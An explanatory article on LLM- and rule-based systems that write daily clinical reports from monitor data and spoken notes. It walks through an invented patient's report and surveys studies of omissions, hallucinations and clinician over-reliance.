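# AI-written daily clinical reports from sensor data and spoken notes, and the risk that physicians stop reasoning for themselves

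## What a daily clinical report is and how it is made

A daily clinical report is a short, software-written summary of one patient's last day or shift, prepared for the clinician in charge. The software uses sensor data, such as heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen). It also uses speech, which may be a nurse's spoken note, a bedside conversation or a patient's own account of the day. Researchers have been turning sensor data into text since the 2000s, and hospitals now use software that turns speech into notes. Systems that combine the two are newer and less common. They are appealing because nobody can read everything that a patient's sensors record. The worry is that physicians will read only the report and in time lose the ability to interpret the source material themselves.

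Take an invented patient, Anna Berg, who is 74 and lies on a surgical ward three days after an operation to remove the right side of her colon. A patch on her chest and a clip on her finger record heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation once a minute, which makes 5,760 readings in 24 hours. Two nurses also leave a spoken note about her, one at 21:30 and one at 06:20. At seven in the morning the physician in charge opens this:

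> Anna Berg, 74. Day 3 after right-sided bowel resection. Tuesday 07:00 to Wednesday 07:00.
>
> Overall: Comfortable day. Heart rate rising slowly.
>
> Circulation: Average heart rate 78 beats per minute on Tuesday morning, 96 over the last six hours. Blood pressure in normal range at all six checks.
>
> Breathing: Average 18 breaths per minute. Oxygen saturation 93–98% without extra oxygen.
>
> Temperature: Highest 37.7 °C, at 04:10.
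>
> Pain: 3 out of 10 in the evening, settled with paracetamol.
>
> Wound drain: 15 ml overnight.
>
> Eating and moving: Half of supper. Two walks to the bathroom with a nurse.
>
> To consider: Rising heart rate may reflect pain or too little fluid.

The heart-rate line is an example of what such a report does well. Mrs Berg's heart rate rose slowly without ever getting high enough to set off an alarm, and each nurse saw only one shift of the rise. But the same half page has four faults that the physician cannot find by reading it. Two are omissions (important facts in the source data that the report leaves out), and two are hallucinations (statements that the source data do not support). Each arose at a different step and is discussed below under that step.

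### Who reads the reports

Intensive care has the most data and the longest history with this kind of software. *Using Natural Language Generation Technology to Improve Information Flows* (Hunter, Gatt and colleagues, 2008) puts the volume at up to ten variables every second, or almost a million measurements per patient per day. It also cites an earlier project in which junior staff, who gave most of the immediate care, spent about 5% of their time looking at the displays. According to the paper, nurses need detail for planning care, doctors need support for decisions, and families want something different, so a summary that suits one group can be poor for another.

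At Duke University Hospital, the health innovation institute DIHI built a handover system for a cardiothoracic intensive care unit with 15 attending physicians. At the end of each shift, the system uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can write and summarise, to produce a summary of each patient for the incoming attending physician. The LLM works from the physicians' own event logs, assessments and plans, and receives no monitor data. Because a physician has already done the interpreting, this is an easier task than producing Mrs Berg's report.

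On ordinary wards, the report often begins as a nurse's note. Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, offers an assistant named Art that drafts the nurse's end-of-shift note from vital signs, flowsheets (the tables that hold routine observations), medication records, orders and earlier notes. The nurse edits the draft and signs it. A physician at Mercy, a large US health system, says they read this note each morning for the key overnight updates before walking into any patient's room. This testimonial comes from a vendor's promotional page, so it doesn't show how common the habit is, but it does suggest that the example of Mrs Berg's physician is plausible.

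The third setting is home monitoring. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,803 days of data from 56 people with dementia, covering blood pressure, heart rate, temperature, sleep and movement between rooms. Clinicians who follow such patients have to work out how they are doing from separate plots and alert logs. Time is also short in outpatient care. A psychiatrist who advised Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, estimated that clinicians have about five minutes to review a patient before a session.

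### Dictation, AI scribes and voice diaries

The spoken material differs by who is speaking and to whom. In dictation, a clinician speaks words meant for the record, and plain dictation software writes them down. An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation, ward round or dictation and drafts the clinical note, selecting, reordering and rewording what was said. Oracle (2026), another maker of record software, brought its scribe to US hospital wards and emergency departments in March. The scribe can draw on several encounters with the same patient to draft a single note. In August, Oracle (2026) added dictation as a separate function.

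Nurses need something different from either, because much of what they record goes into tables rather than paragraphs. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a product that sorts a nurse's spoken observations into separate data fields for vital signs, fluids and assessments. The product also writes shift-level overviews from notes, orders, medications and recent laboratory trends. A number that a nurse spoke at the bedside could therefore enter the record as data and appear in a summary hours later, with nothing to show that it was originally spoken. The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* describes a pilot in which a phone records the bedside conversation, software picks out items such as pain scores, and the nurse reviews them before filing.

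Patients record voice diaries themselves, usually alone. The University of Michigan's *Generative AI Summarization for Dynamic Tracking of Clinical Symptoms* presents an app that prompts psychiatric patients to record one minute of speech a day and gives the clinician a summary before the next appointment. The university has tried the app with 80 participants over 30 or 60 days.

Each of these sources leaves out different information. A dictated note contains only what the clinician thought worth mentioning. A scribe records whatever anyone says aloud, relevant or not, but misses a hard abdomen if the physician feels it and doesn't mention it. A diary contains the patient's symptoms but no examination findings. Some hospital patients cannot speak, which *Toward Relieving Clinician Burden by Automatically Generating Progress Notes* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2024) gives as one reason for working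 from chart data instead of conversation.

### The rule-based method: BT-Nurse

Before LLMs, data-to-text systems, which turn numbers such as heart-rate readings into sentences, ran on rules that people wrote by hand. Hunter, Freer and colleagues (2011) built the most ambitious medical example, BT-Nurse, to summarise a twelve-hour nursing shift for one baby in the neonatal intensive care unit of the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. It used the unit's electronic record, which contained physiological signals at one reading per second, plus the hourly observations, drugs, equipment settings and typed remarks that staff entered at the cot-side. Six modules processed the data in sequence, passing results along through an ontology, a formal vocabulary of medical concepts and the relations between them.

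1. Data translation converts the record into the terms of the ontology. This includes a little free text: from the typed phrase "bolus of sodium chloride infusing" the module creates a drug-administration event, with sodium chloride as the drug and infusion as the method.
2. Data pre-processing fills gaps. If nobody entered the time at which a baby received a breathing tube, the module estimates it from the hourly ventilation observations.
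3. Signal analysis removes artefacts, such as false readings from a loose sensor, and then extracts events. Some are short, like a bradycardia (a spell of slow heartbeat) or a desaturation (a drop in oxygen). Others are long, like a trend or a stretch within the normal range.
4. Data interpretation applies medical knowledge in the form of if-then rules, which the researchers drew up with a consultant neonatologist and a senior neonatal nurse. The rules estimate how much each event matters, combine findings into higher-level states such as respiratory acidosis (blood that has turned acid because the lungs do not clear enough carbon dioxide), and infer which event caused which.
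5. Document planning chooses the content and its order. A section such as the baby's current status has fixed slots. For the events of the shift, the module picks a small number of key events by medical significance and builds a paragraph around each.
6. Microplanning and realisation turns the chosen items into English. Rules select a verb and its arguments for each item, merge related items into longer sentences, and hand the result to a grammar engine that takes care of word order and endings.

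Because people wrote every rule, an engineer can in principle trace a sentence back to the data and the rule behind it. But the system can include only what someone foresaw, and its prose does not tell a story very well. Hunter, Gatt and colleagues printed text from an earlier prototype in the same project, which covered 45 minutes instead of twelve hours, beside a version that clinicians had written from the same data. The clinicians' version follows an emergency step by step: suction, falling oxygen, a baby pale and unresponsive, the breathing tube out at 17:02 and a new one in by 17:08. The computer's version contains "The baby was resuscitated. The baby had bruised skin."

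There is a subtler fault in that sample. The computer text opens with a core temperature of 36.9 °C and ends with the temperature having "rapidly increased to 35.0", which makes no sense unless it fell in between. It had: the clinicians' text gives 32.7 °C at 17:08. The software reported the recovery and left out the fall. (Staff who worked from these computer texts nonetheless chose treatments about as well as staff who worked from graphs.)

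BT-Nurse ran on the ward for two months, using live data. Towards the end of selected shifts it produced a summary of a baby in under a minute, and the nurse responsible for that baby rated it. Outgoing nurses judged whether it would help them write their own summary, and incoming nurses judged whether it would help them plan care. Of the unit's 93 nurses, 54 gave 165 ratings on 148 summaries of 31 babies. They found the text understandable in 90% of the ratings, accurate in 70% and helpful in 59%. They rarely disagreed outright (5.5% for accuracy and 7.9% for helpfulness), and the remaining answers were neutral. The neutral answers about accuracy are hard to interpret, because some of those nurses may not have checked.

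The free-text comments are more informative than the scores. One nurse who had been caring for the baby wrote, "BT picked up the change in HR trend that I had not noticed." Mrs Berg's heart-rate line has the same benefit. But this is a single remark, and nobody counted how often this happened.

Most of the comments were complaints. Hunter and colleagues divided them into 237 points, of which 109 concerned missing content. Many of these were requests for topics outside BT-Nurse's scope, since it covered only breathing and circulation out of ten body systems. Even after the researchers set those aside, requests for more content far outnumbered requests for less. One nurse wanted the text to mention a very small baby's size 2.0 breathing tube. BT-Nurse never included tube size because it seldom matters, although it mattered for this baby. Another 46 points concerned wrong content, mostly from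 software bugs. For instance, the list of current problems sometimes included ones that staff had already resolved.

These nurses were unusually well placed to notice a gap, because the outgoing ones had just worked the shift and the incoming ones had a spoken handover and the charts. A physician who first learns of the night's events from the report would have had no reason to complain about the tube. So the number of complaints is probably a poor estimate of what a less informed reader would catch. BT-Nurse also falls short of the combined report because all the words in its input were typed, not spoken.

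### The LLM method, and where facts go missing

Engineers give an LLM the data and an instruction, called the prompt, and the model generates the text from patterns it learned in training, without hand-written rules for choosing a verb or ordering a paragraph. The result reads far better than "The baby had bruised skin". But a good deal of ordinary software still surrounds the model, and facts can be lost before they reach it.

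*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system installed in three Taipei hospitals. For each section of the handover document, the nursing software queries the relevant database, attaches a prompt for that section, sends both to the LLM (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) and formats the reply. A nurse then checks the document. The prompts for measurements and test results come with a time window: 8 hours for vital signs and blood glucose, 24 hours for imaging, 48 hours for laboratory results and six days for cultures. The vital signs sent to the model would therefore not show a fever that ended nine hours earlier. If the search for X-rays and scans returns nothing, the prompt tells the model to write that no radiology reports are available, so a reader could not tell whether the patient had no scan or the query failed.

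The Taipei prompts also forbid the model to add values, assumptions or inferences. A model can easily follow that rule when listing temperatures, but the final section calls for nursing recommendations, including priority interventions and areas for special attention, which seem to require inference.

Shukla and colleagues compared three ways of giving sensor data to the model. In the simplest, the model receives the raw numbers as text and has to do all the arithmetic itself, which LLMs do badly when the series is long. In the second, ordinary code computes statistics for each signal (mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation) and flags abnormal values, and the model receives only these results. In the third, code plots the day as charts with the thresholds drawn in, and a model that accepts images describes them. Charts did best in their test, but they were paired with the strongest of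 the models. Even then, event recall for abnormal readings (the share of the important events in the data that the report mentions) was below half.

The first error in Mrs Berg's report occurred here. Between 03:20 and 04:00 she took about 27 breaths a minute, roughly 50% more than usual. That episode only raises her mean over the day's 1,440 minutes from 17.7 to 18.0, so the report gives 18. The maximum would have reflected the episode, but one stray reading when the patch slips can raise the maximum just as much as forty minutes of fast breathing. A system therefore has to test explicitly for duration. Shukla and colleagues did this in their answer key, where they counted an abnormality as sustained once it had lasted 30 minutes.

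Newer designs include such tests. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) describes an AI agent, here a model that can call other programs as it works. One program tests whether a variable stays beyond a threshold for a set number of readings. Another tests whether it has changed by a given amount within a window, and a third classifies an event as new, ongoing or resolved. A fourth assembles a narrative of the whole stay in intensive care. What counts as an event depends heavily on the threshold, which the caller supplies. Mrs Berg's forty minutes would count with a limit of 25 breaths a minute, but not with a limit of 30.

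Other systems summarise in layers. The system in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026), which sends news of older adults to relatives living elsewhere, turns home-sensor readings into sentences, the sentences into a summary for each category, and those summaries into one text for the day. A researcher checked four days of its output against the raw data and found no objectively incorrect facts. Checking each fact in a summary can catch invented facts but not omissions, which every layer of condensing can introduce. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), the LLM receives statistics from a wearable device together with the inferences of a second model trained on sensor data, so a sentence in its summary may rest on an estimate rather than a sensor measurement.

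Spoken notes are processed in two stages. Recognition software converts the recording to text, and a model then extracts or summarises what matters. *Multilingual Framework for Risk Assessment and Symptom Tracking (MRAST)* follows this order for patients' diary recordings, with a symptom-extraction service as the second stage. The model receives only the transcript, so it cannot check the words against the recording. The night nurse said that Mrs Berg's drain had produced fifty millilitres, but the recogniser wrote fifteen. Fifteen was also an ordinary amount, so the later stages had no way to detect the error.

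The same nurse also said that Mrs Berg's right shoulder had begun to ache and that her belly felt tighter than the day before. The recogniser transcribed this correctly, but the summary left it out because the report's pain field already held a score from the evening note and a vague remark about a shoulder seemed redundant. A surgeon would consider the remark important, because fast breathing, a rising heart rate, a tight belly and shoulder pain can together point to a leak where the two ends of the bowel meet, which is an emergency.

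Soni and Demner-Fushman saw this sort of misjudged selection when they had LLMs write an intensive-care physician's next progress note from the previous note and everything that had entered the chart since, on average about 1,475 rows of data. To stay within the input limit they had set, they fed the chart to the model in pieces and had it update a running summary with each one. Although they told the model the patient's main complaints, it might still pick out general vital signs for a patient with diabetes and leave out the glucose. In almost half of the cases they examined, the chart summary missed the relevant details. The models in this 2024 study are old by now, but their age alone does not explain the difficulty, because relevance depends on the patient, as it did with the breathing tube in Edinburgh.

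The wording of a report can also leave out details a physician needs. *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026) reproduces a model's summary of an intensive-care patient, written for forecasting rather than for a ward round. The summary is fluent and full of figures, but it gives a coma score that starts at 8, improves to 14 (15 is fully alert) and "then decreased", without stating how far it fell or when. A drop to 13 would call for a very different response from a drop to 6.

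A model can also add false information when it writes the report. One note in Soni and Demner-Fushman's sample had the patient's haemoglobin rising to 7.5 g/dL, a value that appeared in neither the previous note nor the chart summary. In Mrs Berg's case, the evening nurse said that her pain was three out of ten and that she had turned down paracetamol. The report says the pain "settled with paracetamol", because sentences about mild pain and paracetamol usually end that way. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) tested an LLM on 40 recordings from Austrian nursing homes and reports useful information in every summary, alongside inaccurate content and incorrect inferences. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that older models' inventions were mostly in the plan and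 their omissions mostly in the examination findings and the history.

MIND, a system by Zou and colleagues, comes closest to combining both kinds of input. It is a dashboard for mental health clinicians that combines data from phones and wearables with survey scores, clinical notes and transcripts of therapy sessions. Rules search the numbers for outliers, trends, comparisons between periods, differences between two dates, and extremes. Each fact fills a template, such as one stating that average sleep fell from one value to another. LLM modules then combine these facts with the notes and transcripts and write the result in plain sentences. It is sensible to use code for the arithmetic and an LLM for the prose. But MIND covers the weeks between appointments rather than a single day, and the 16 clinicians who tried it worked through simulated cases.

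Each statement in a MIND report also has a source link to the reading or recording it is based on. Clicking the link opens the chart or the highlighted passage of the transcript. In Mrs Berg's case, anyone who clicked and listened could catch the paracetamol and the fifteen millilitres. The links would not reveal that her shoulder was left out, because only sentences in the report have them.

### Terms for what happens to the reader

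The five clinicians who helped design MIND asked for those links partly because they feared that ready-made insights would keep clinicians like themselves from engaging with the case. The literature uses several terms for this problem, and they differ in meaning.

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when checking it would have shown it to be wrong or incomplete. For example, Mrs Berg's physician could see from the drug chart that she took no paracetamol, but does not open it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output over other evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. According to *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a 2026 position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, automation bias is to be expected where clinicians see the output as authoritative or infallible. Anchoring means staying too close to the first interpretation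 one reads, as when the physician does not think of a leak because the report's last line suggests pain or too little fluid.

Those three can happen on a single morning, while two further terms describe effects of years of use. Deskilling is the loss of an ability a clinician once had, through lack of practice. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* (2026) treats over-reliance as its precursor. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* applies the idea to software that gives physicians a finished narrative, since experienced doctors may slowly get worse at forming hypotheses without one. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire an ability because a system always did the task. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced the two terms together. Researchers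 can look for deskilling by testing the same physicians before and after they start using a system. A trainee who never learned to read a night's worth of monitor data has no earlier score, so researchers can only compare that trainee with someone who trained without the software.

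## Tests of accuracy: what the reports contain, omit and invent

The harm over-reliance can do depends on how often the reports are wrong and what kinds of mistakes they contain. Researchers have mostly tested the two tasks separately, comparing either summaries of sensor data with the readings or notes with the speech they were based on. Readers therefore have to infer the accuracy of a report like Mrs Berg's from separate studies. Every such test also needs a list of what the report should contain, and the rules for compiling that list can change the result as much as changing the software can.

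### Sensor data: a benchmark of daily summaries

For their comparison of raw numbers, statistics and charts, Shukla and colleagues set aside 100 patient-days of the dementia data. No clinician marked the important events. Ordinary code produced the answer key from fixed limits: 50–90 beats per minute for heart rate, 90–140 mmHg for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures), 60–90 mmHg for diastolic pressure and 35.0–37.5 °C for temperature. A vital sign outside its limits put an abnormality into the key, and if it stayed outside for at least 30 minutes, the key also gained a sustained abnormality. A summary earned credit for an event if it named the right vital sign together with an explicit term for abnormality, such as "high blood pressure". The two main scores are:

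> Event recall = events in the key that the summary mentions ÷ all events in the key
>
> Coverage = signals recorded that day that the summary mentions ÷ all signals recorded that day

In the example of Mrs Berg, her sensors and the nurses' checks recorded five signals: heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. Her report mentions all five, so its coverage is 100%.

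To calculate event recall, this example uses the limits above plus one of 25 breaths a minute, since the benchmark has none for breathing. Three signals exceeded their limits: heart rate (an average of 96 over the last six hours), temperature (37.7 °C) and breathing (about 27 a minute). Heart rate and breathing stayed out of range for more than half an hour. If the temperature did so for only ten minutes, there were three abnormalities, two of them sustained. The report gives the heart rate and temperature but leaves out the fast breathing. A physician who knows the limits would credit it with two of the three abnormalities (67%) and one of the two sustained ones (50%). Under the benchmark's stricter rule, the report scores 0 out of 3 because it doesn't call either figure abnormal.

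The same rule can be too lenient. On 11 June 2019, one patient in the dataset had a systolic pressure of 188 mmHg at 14:36 and at least six more readings between 173 and 183 from 17:18 to 17:55. The LLM's summary gave a peak of 150, sustained from 13:00 to 13:30. This statement satisfies the rule because it names the right vital sign and calls it abnormally high, even though the peak is 38 mmHg too low and the episode is more than an hour too early. Shukla and colleagues, who report this case, conclude that a proper test must also check values and times.

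Their results were as follows.

| Input | Model | Abnormalities mentioned | Sustained abnormalities mentioned | Coverage | Clarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 46.4% | 3.27 |
| Raw numbers | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 41.4% | 4.00 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0% | 31.5% | 1.70 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1% | 0% | 15.6% | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 0% | 99.3% | 3.38 |
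| Statistics | Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 40% | 94.2% | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-12B | 27.1% | 20% | 56.6% | 1.87 |
| Statistics | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 60% | 15.6% | 1.79 |
| Charts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 100% | 2.71 |

Another LLM rated the clarity of each text, meaning how coherent, readable and professional it was. Llama-3-8B got 4.00, the best rating in the study, both when it mentioned a third of the abnormalities and when it mentioned none. The chart-based summaries contained the most events but ranked second to last and last on SummaC and AlignScore, two automatic measures of agreement between a summary and its source. A hospital that chose its software by these scores could easily choose the wrong one.

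Some of the failures were false statements, which are worse than omissions. A fluent summary of one patient's day read "Blood pressure remained within normal limits," although the patient's systolic pressure had reached 177 mmHg. A physician who finds no mention of blood pressure may look it up, but has no reason to after reading that sentence.

The ranking of the three methods is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the chart method used a stronger model and the prompts differed. The prompt for raw numbers gave no limits for normal values, so a model had to guess that a heart rate of 92 would count as abnormal. The prompts for statistics and charts listed all the limits. The chart prompt also dictated the phrase "was Abnormally High", the kind of wording that earns credit. It covered one signal at a time and required the model to name that signal, which makes full coverage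 almost automatic.

The data also contained very few events. Recall for sustained abnormalities takes only the values 0, 20, 40, 60 and 100%, as it would if the 100 days contained five of them. Most of the other percentages fit a total of about 48 abnormalities, which would mean the charts beat the best text-based result by about four events. Shukla and colleagues describe a way to flag hallucinations but do not publish a hallucination rate. Their best-supported finding is that the quality of a summary's prose did not indicate whether it contained the abnormal readings.

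### Newer models, and what the sensors miss

The models in that benchmark are now old. The closest evidence on newer ones comes from *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 LLMs on more than 20,000 cases drawn from health signals such as glucose, sleep recordings and vital signs during surgery. The models wrote short programs to analyse the data files instead of reading long rows of figures.

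On calculating statistics, such as the share of time that glucose stayed in range, the best models scored 0.94 out of 1. On finding when an event began or ended, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.50, compared with 0.21 for a naive baseline. Specialised software scored 0.78 on the part of this task for which Li and colleagues had a comparison. On tasks about how a person's health had developed over several visits or sessions, no model scored above 0.55, which is only slightly above the naive baseline's 0.50.

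This pattern resembles the error in Mrs Berg's breathing line, where the average was right but the forty minutes were missing. Models are getting better at locating events. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best in the dementia benchmark, scored only 0.32 on this task, so its successor made a large gain, and newer models have come out since. Li and colleagues also kept the toolbox deliberately small, and a hospital could give the model a dedicated event detector. But they found no meaningful correlation between a model's general intelligence score and its score on health signals, so a hospital can't assume that a more intelligent model will interpret monitor data better. Their tasks range from eye movements to coughs, and none involves writing a daily report. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (Han, Beyan and colleagues, 2026), a review from September, still lists hallucination,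 reasoning about time and the lack of standard tests among the field's open problems.

A report can match the sensor data perfectly and still omit whatever the sensors missed. In the home-monitoring system of *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, the kitchen had several motion and contact sensors, while time outdoors registered only as steps on a watch and a signal from the front hall. The daily summaries covered the kitchen in detail and outings only briefly. The LLM also lacked a baseline for step counts and could describe an ordinary day as "minimal movement", until the researchers added each person's averages and ranges for the past 30 days. Mrs Berg's sensors have the same bias. They produce thousands of readings about her heart and lungs but none about her belly, so the report could only have included information about her belly from the nurse's spoken remark.

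### Speech: three commercial scribes

For speech, the most detailed test covers products that clinics already use. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, 45 were American outpatient visits from a research collection, and the researchers wrote the other 40. No real patient took part. Two of the products received replayed audio, and the third received transcripts.

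An AI model checked every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of these important enough to pursue. Two other AI reviewers then examined each one, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This process left 618 verified errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The researchers build commercial evaluation tools, as SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) points out, but they have released their prompts and findings for others to check.

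The products had no access to a patient record, which in a hospital would often supply the name, sex and date. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%.

The largest group of errors, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, a drug such a patient may urgently need. Two products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. An ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) that still had to be booked was recorded as performed in the clinic that day. When a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to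 a wrist brace, two products recorded the splint as if the patient had received it.

In the error most relevant to reports that combine speech and sensor data, a patient mentioned a temperature taken at home, and the note listed it among the measured vital signs as 13.7 °C. Any reader would notice that this figure is wrong. But if the software had changed 38.7 to 37.7, the number would have looked like a sensor reading, and nobody would have questioned it, as happened with Mrs Berg's fifteen millilitres.

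These consultations were outpatient visits, mostly with one clinician and one patient in a quiet room. A nurse's spoken note is shorter and more purposeful, so it should be easier to summarise, but a ward at night may be noisier. The study provides no evidence on either point.

### Why published error rates differ so much

One note in three sounds far worse than the best-known figures for LLM-written notes. Fox and colleagues cite the largest sentence-by-sentence study, in which Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives published hallucination rates of 1.47% to 61.6%.

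Much of the difference is arithmetic. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the probability that a note of n sentences contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853ⁿ. That is 14% for 10 sentences, 31% for 25 and 52% for 50. Omissions add up faster because a transcript has many more sentences than a note. If each transcript sentence has a 3.45% chance of being omitted, a note on a 100-sentence conversation would leave out three or four on average, and 97% of such notes would leave out at least one.

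Errors cluster in bad notes, so these percentages are too high. In the Fox census, the median note had no verified error and the worst had 18. The 31% for a 25-sentence note matches the census figure only by coincidence, since the census counted omissions and wrong values as well as hallucinations. But the calculation shows that a vendor advertising "98.5% accurate" and a critic reporting errors in a third of notes could be describing the same product. A physician who reads twenty reports every morning, one per patient, needs to know the error rate per report.

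The reviewer's strictness has an even larger effect. Fox and colleagues took 115 of their notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had the same AI model review them again under a lenient instruction: keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note enters the record. The results for the same notes were:

| Reviewer | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
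|---|---|---|
| One AI model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| A different company's model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| The first model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Fox and colleagues do not regard any of these figures as the true rate. There is slight evidence that clinicians lean towards the lenient end. The researchers had hidden 13 candidates that the strict reviewers had rejected among the verified errors, and the two clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these sessions, so they may simply have tended to agree with whatever had been flagged.

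A strict standard for confirming errors reduces the count of omissions most. A reviewer can check for an invented fact by searching the transcript, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The strict reviewers confirmed 24.6% of suspected inventions and 6.1% of suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 suspected omissions that they rejected, 10 were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a reader would not have looked there. This helps explain why omissions make up 23% of the errors in this census but between 54% and 86% in earlier audits with human reviewers. Differences in the products and the consultations must also account for part of the gap, but nobody can say how much. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the census, reports that AI models that check notes for errors also do much better with what a note contains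 than with what it lacks.

Studies agree better when they count in the same unit. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes from real visits and found an accidental omission in 18% of them, against 15.4% in the Fox census. SmarterArticles reports that the physicians in this pilot also found errors in 19 notes (5.3%) that they rated as posing a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. The article also cites a May 2026 report by Ontario's Auditor General that counted products with errors. In simulated consultations with 20 scribes approved in the province, 9 fabricated information, 12 recorded the wrong drug and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health. A single mistake was enough for a product to be counted, so these figures give little indication of how often a given note is wrong.

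### Daily notes from intensive-care rounds

Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a daily clinical report in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. On an intensive-care round, physicians, nurses, pharmacists and respiratory therapists discuss what has happened to a patient in the past day and what to do next. The researchers had LLMs write daily progress notes from transcripts of simulated rounds based on real cases. Staff checked the transcripts first, so the study provides little evidence about speech recognition. The LLMs received monitor readings only if someone on the round had read them aloud.

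Physicians divided five cases into clinical elements and judged how the notes handled each one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 69% of the elements right, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 80%. The newer model omitted fewer elements (9.3% instead of 21.6%) but added more that nobody had said (3.9% instead of 1.3%). The remaining errors were partial. The newer model's notes were also twice as long, at about 1,090 words instead of 535, and the study could not determine whether it reasoned better or simply wrote more. Both models are old, but the trade-off between brevity and completeness is likely to persist in newer ones, because a physician with twenty patients wants only half a page on each.

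Some of the additions came from the template. The researchers had put a heading for each organ system into the prompt to reduce omissions, but the models sometimes filled in headings that nobody had discussed. One note included "No transfusion indicated at present", although the team had never mentioned a transfusion. A colleague who read this the next day would assume that somebody had considered a transfusion and decided against it.

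The partial errors often left out the detail that made a fact informative. A nurse was worried because a patient was passing less urine and had already taken in ten litres more fluid than they had lost. The note included the nurse's worry but omitted the ten litres. Another patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen by 0.3 in 72 hours, but the note omitted the time period. The raters considered most errors harmless or nearly so. This is only partly reassuring, because the raters knew which model had written each note, one of the five cases had also been used to tune the prompt, and the three physicians agreed only moderately before discussion on what counted as an error.

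Whether 80% is good depends on what it replaces, and people also leave out a lot. Verma and colleagues cite a study in which trainee physicians omitted 22.9% of the relevant data from their notes for intensive-care rounds and 42.4% from their spoken presentations. In another study, trainees misreported 38.9% of laboratory results on rounds, mostly by leaving them out, and the rest of the team caught only 7.8% of these errors. A scribe cannot recover data that nobody said aloud, and it will usually lose more. If a presentation contains 58% of the data and the scribe keeps 91% of that, the note contains 53%. This is the best argument for combining speech with sensor data, because software that reads the monitor directly does not depend on what a trainee remembers to say.

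Few studies directly compare software with physicians. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physicians' notes scored higher than the LLM's on correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5), patient safety (4.50 against 4.06) and, by a smaller margin, completeness (4.16 against 4.00). These scores are now two years old and mainly of historical interest.

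### Errors that pass from one report to the next

In the last line of Wednesday's report, the software wrote that Mrs Berg's rising heart rate "may reflect pain or too little fluid", although no clinician had proposed either cause. Once the report is in her record, that line looks like any other clinical opinion, and the software may use the report when writing Thursday's.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens to such a line. They took the records of 300 intensive-care admissions that predated LLMs. In each record, an LLM rewrote one passage of an existing note, then added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record, worded as a possibility. They call such an addition diagnostic overcall. A second LLM, the reader, summarised the hospital stay from the whole record, once with the added diagnosis and once without it. Both versions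 contained the rewritten passage.

The main model tested, the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4, repeated the diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the condition commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related conditions and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The summaries almost always still called the diagnosis possible. Standard quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that monitored its software with those scores would not notice the repeated diagnoses.

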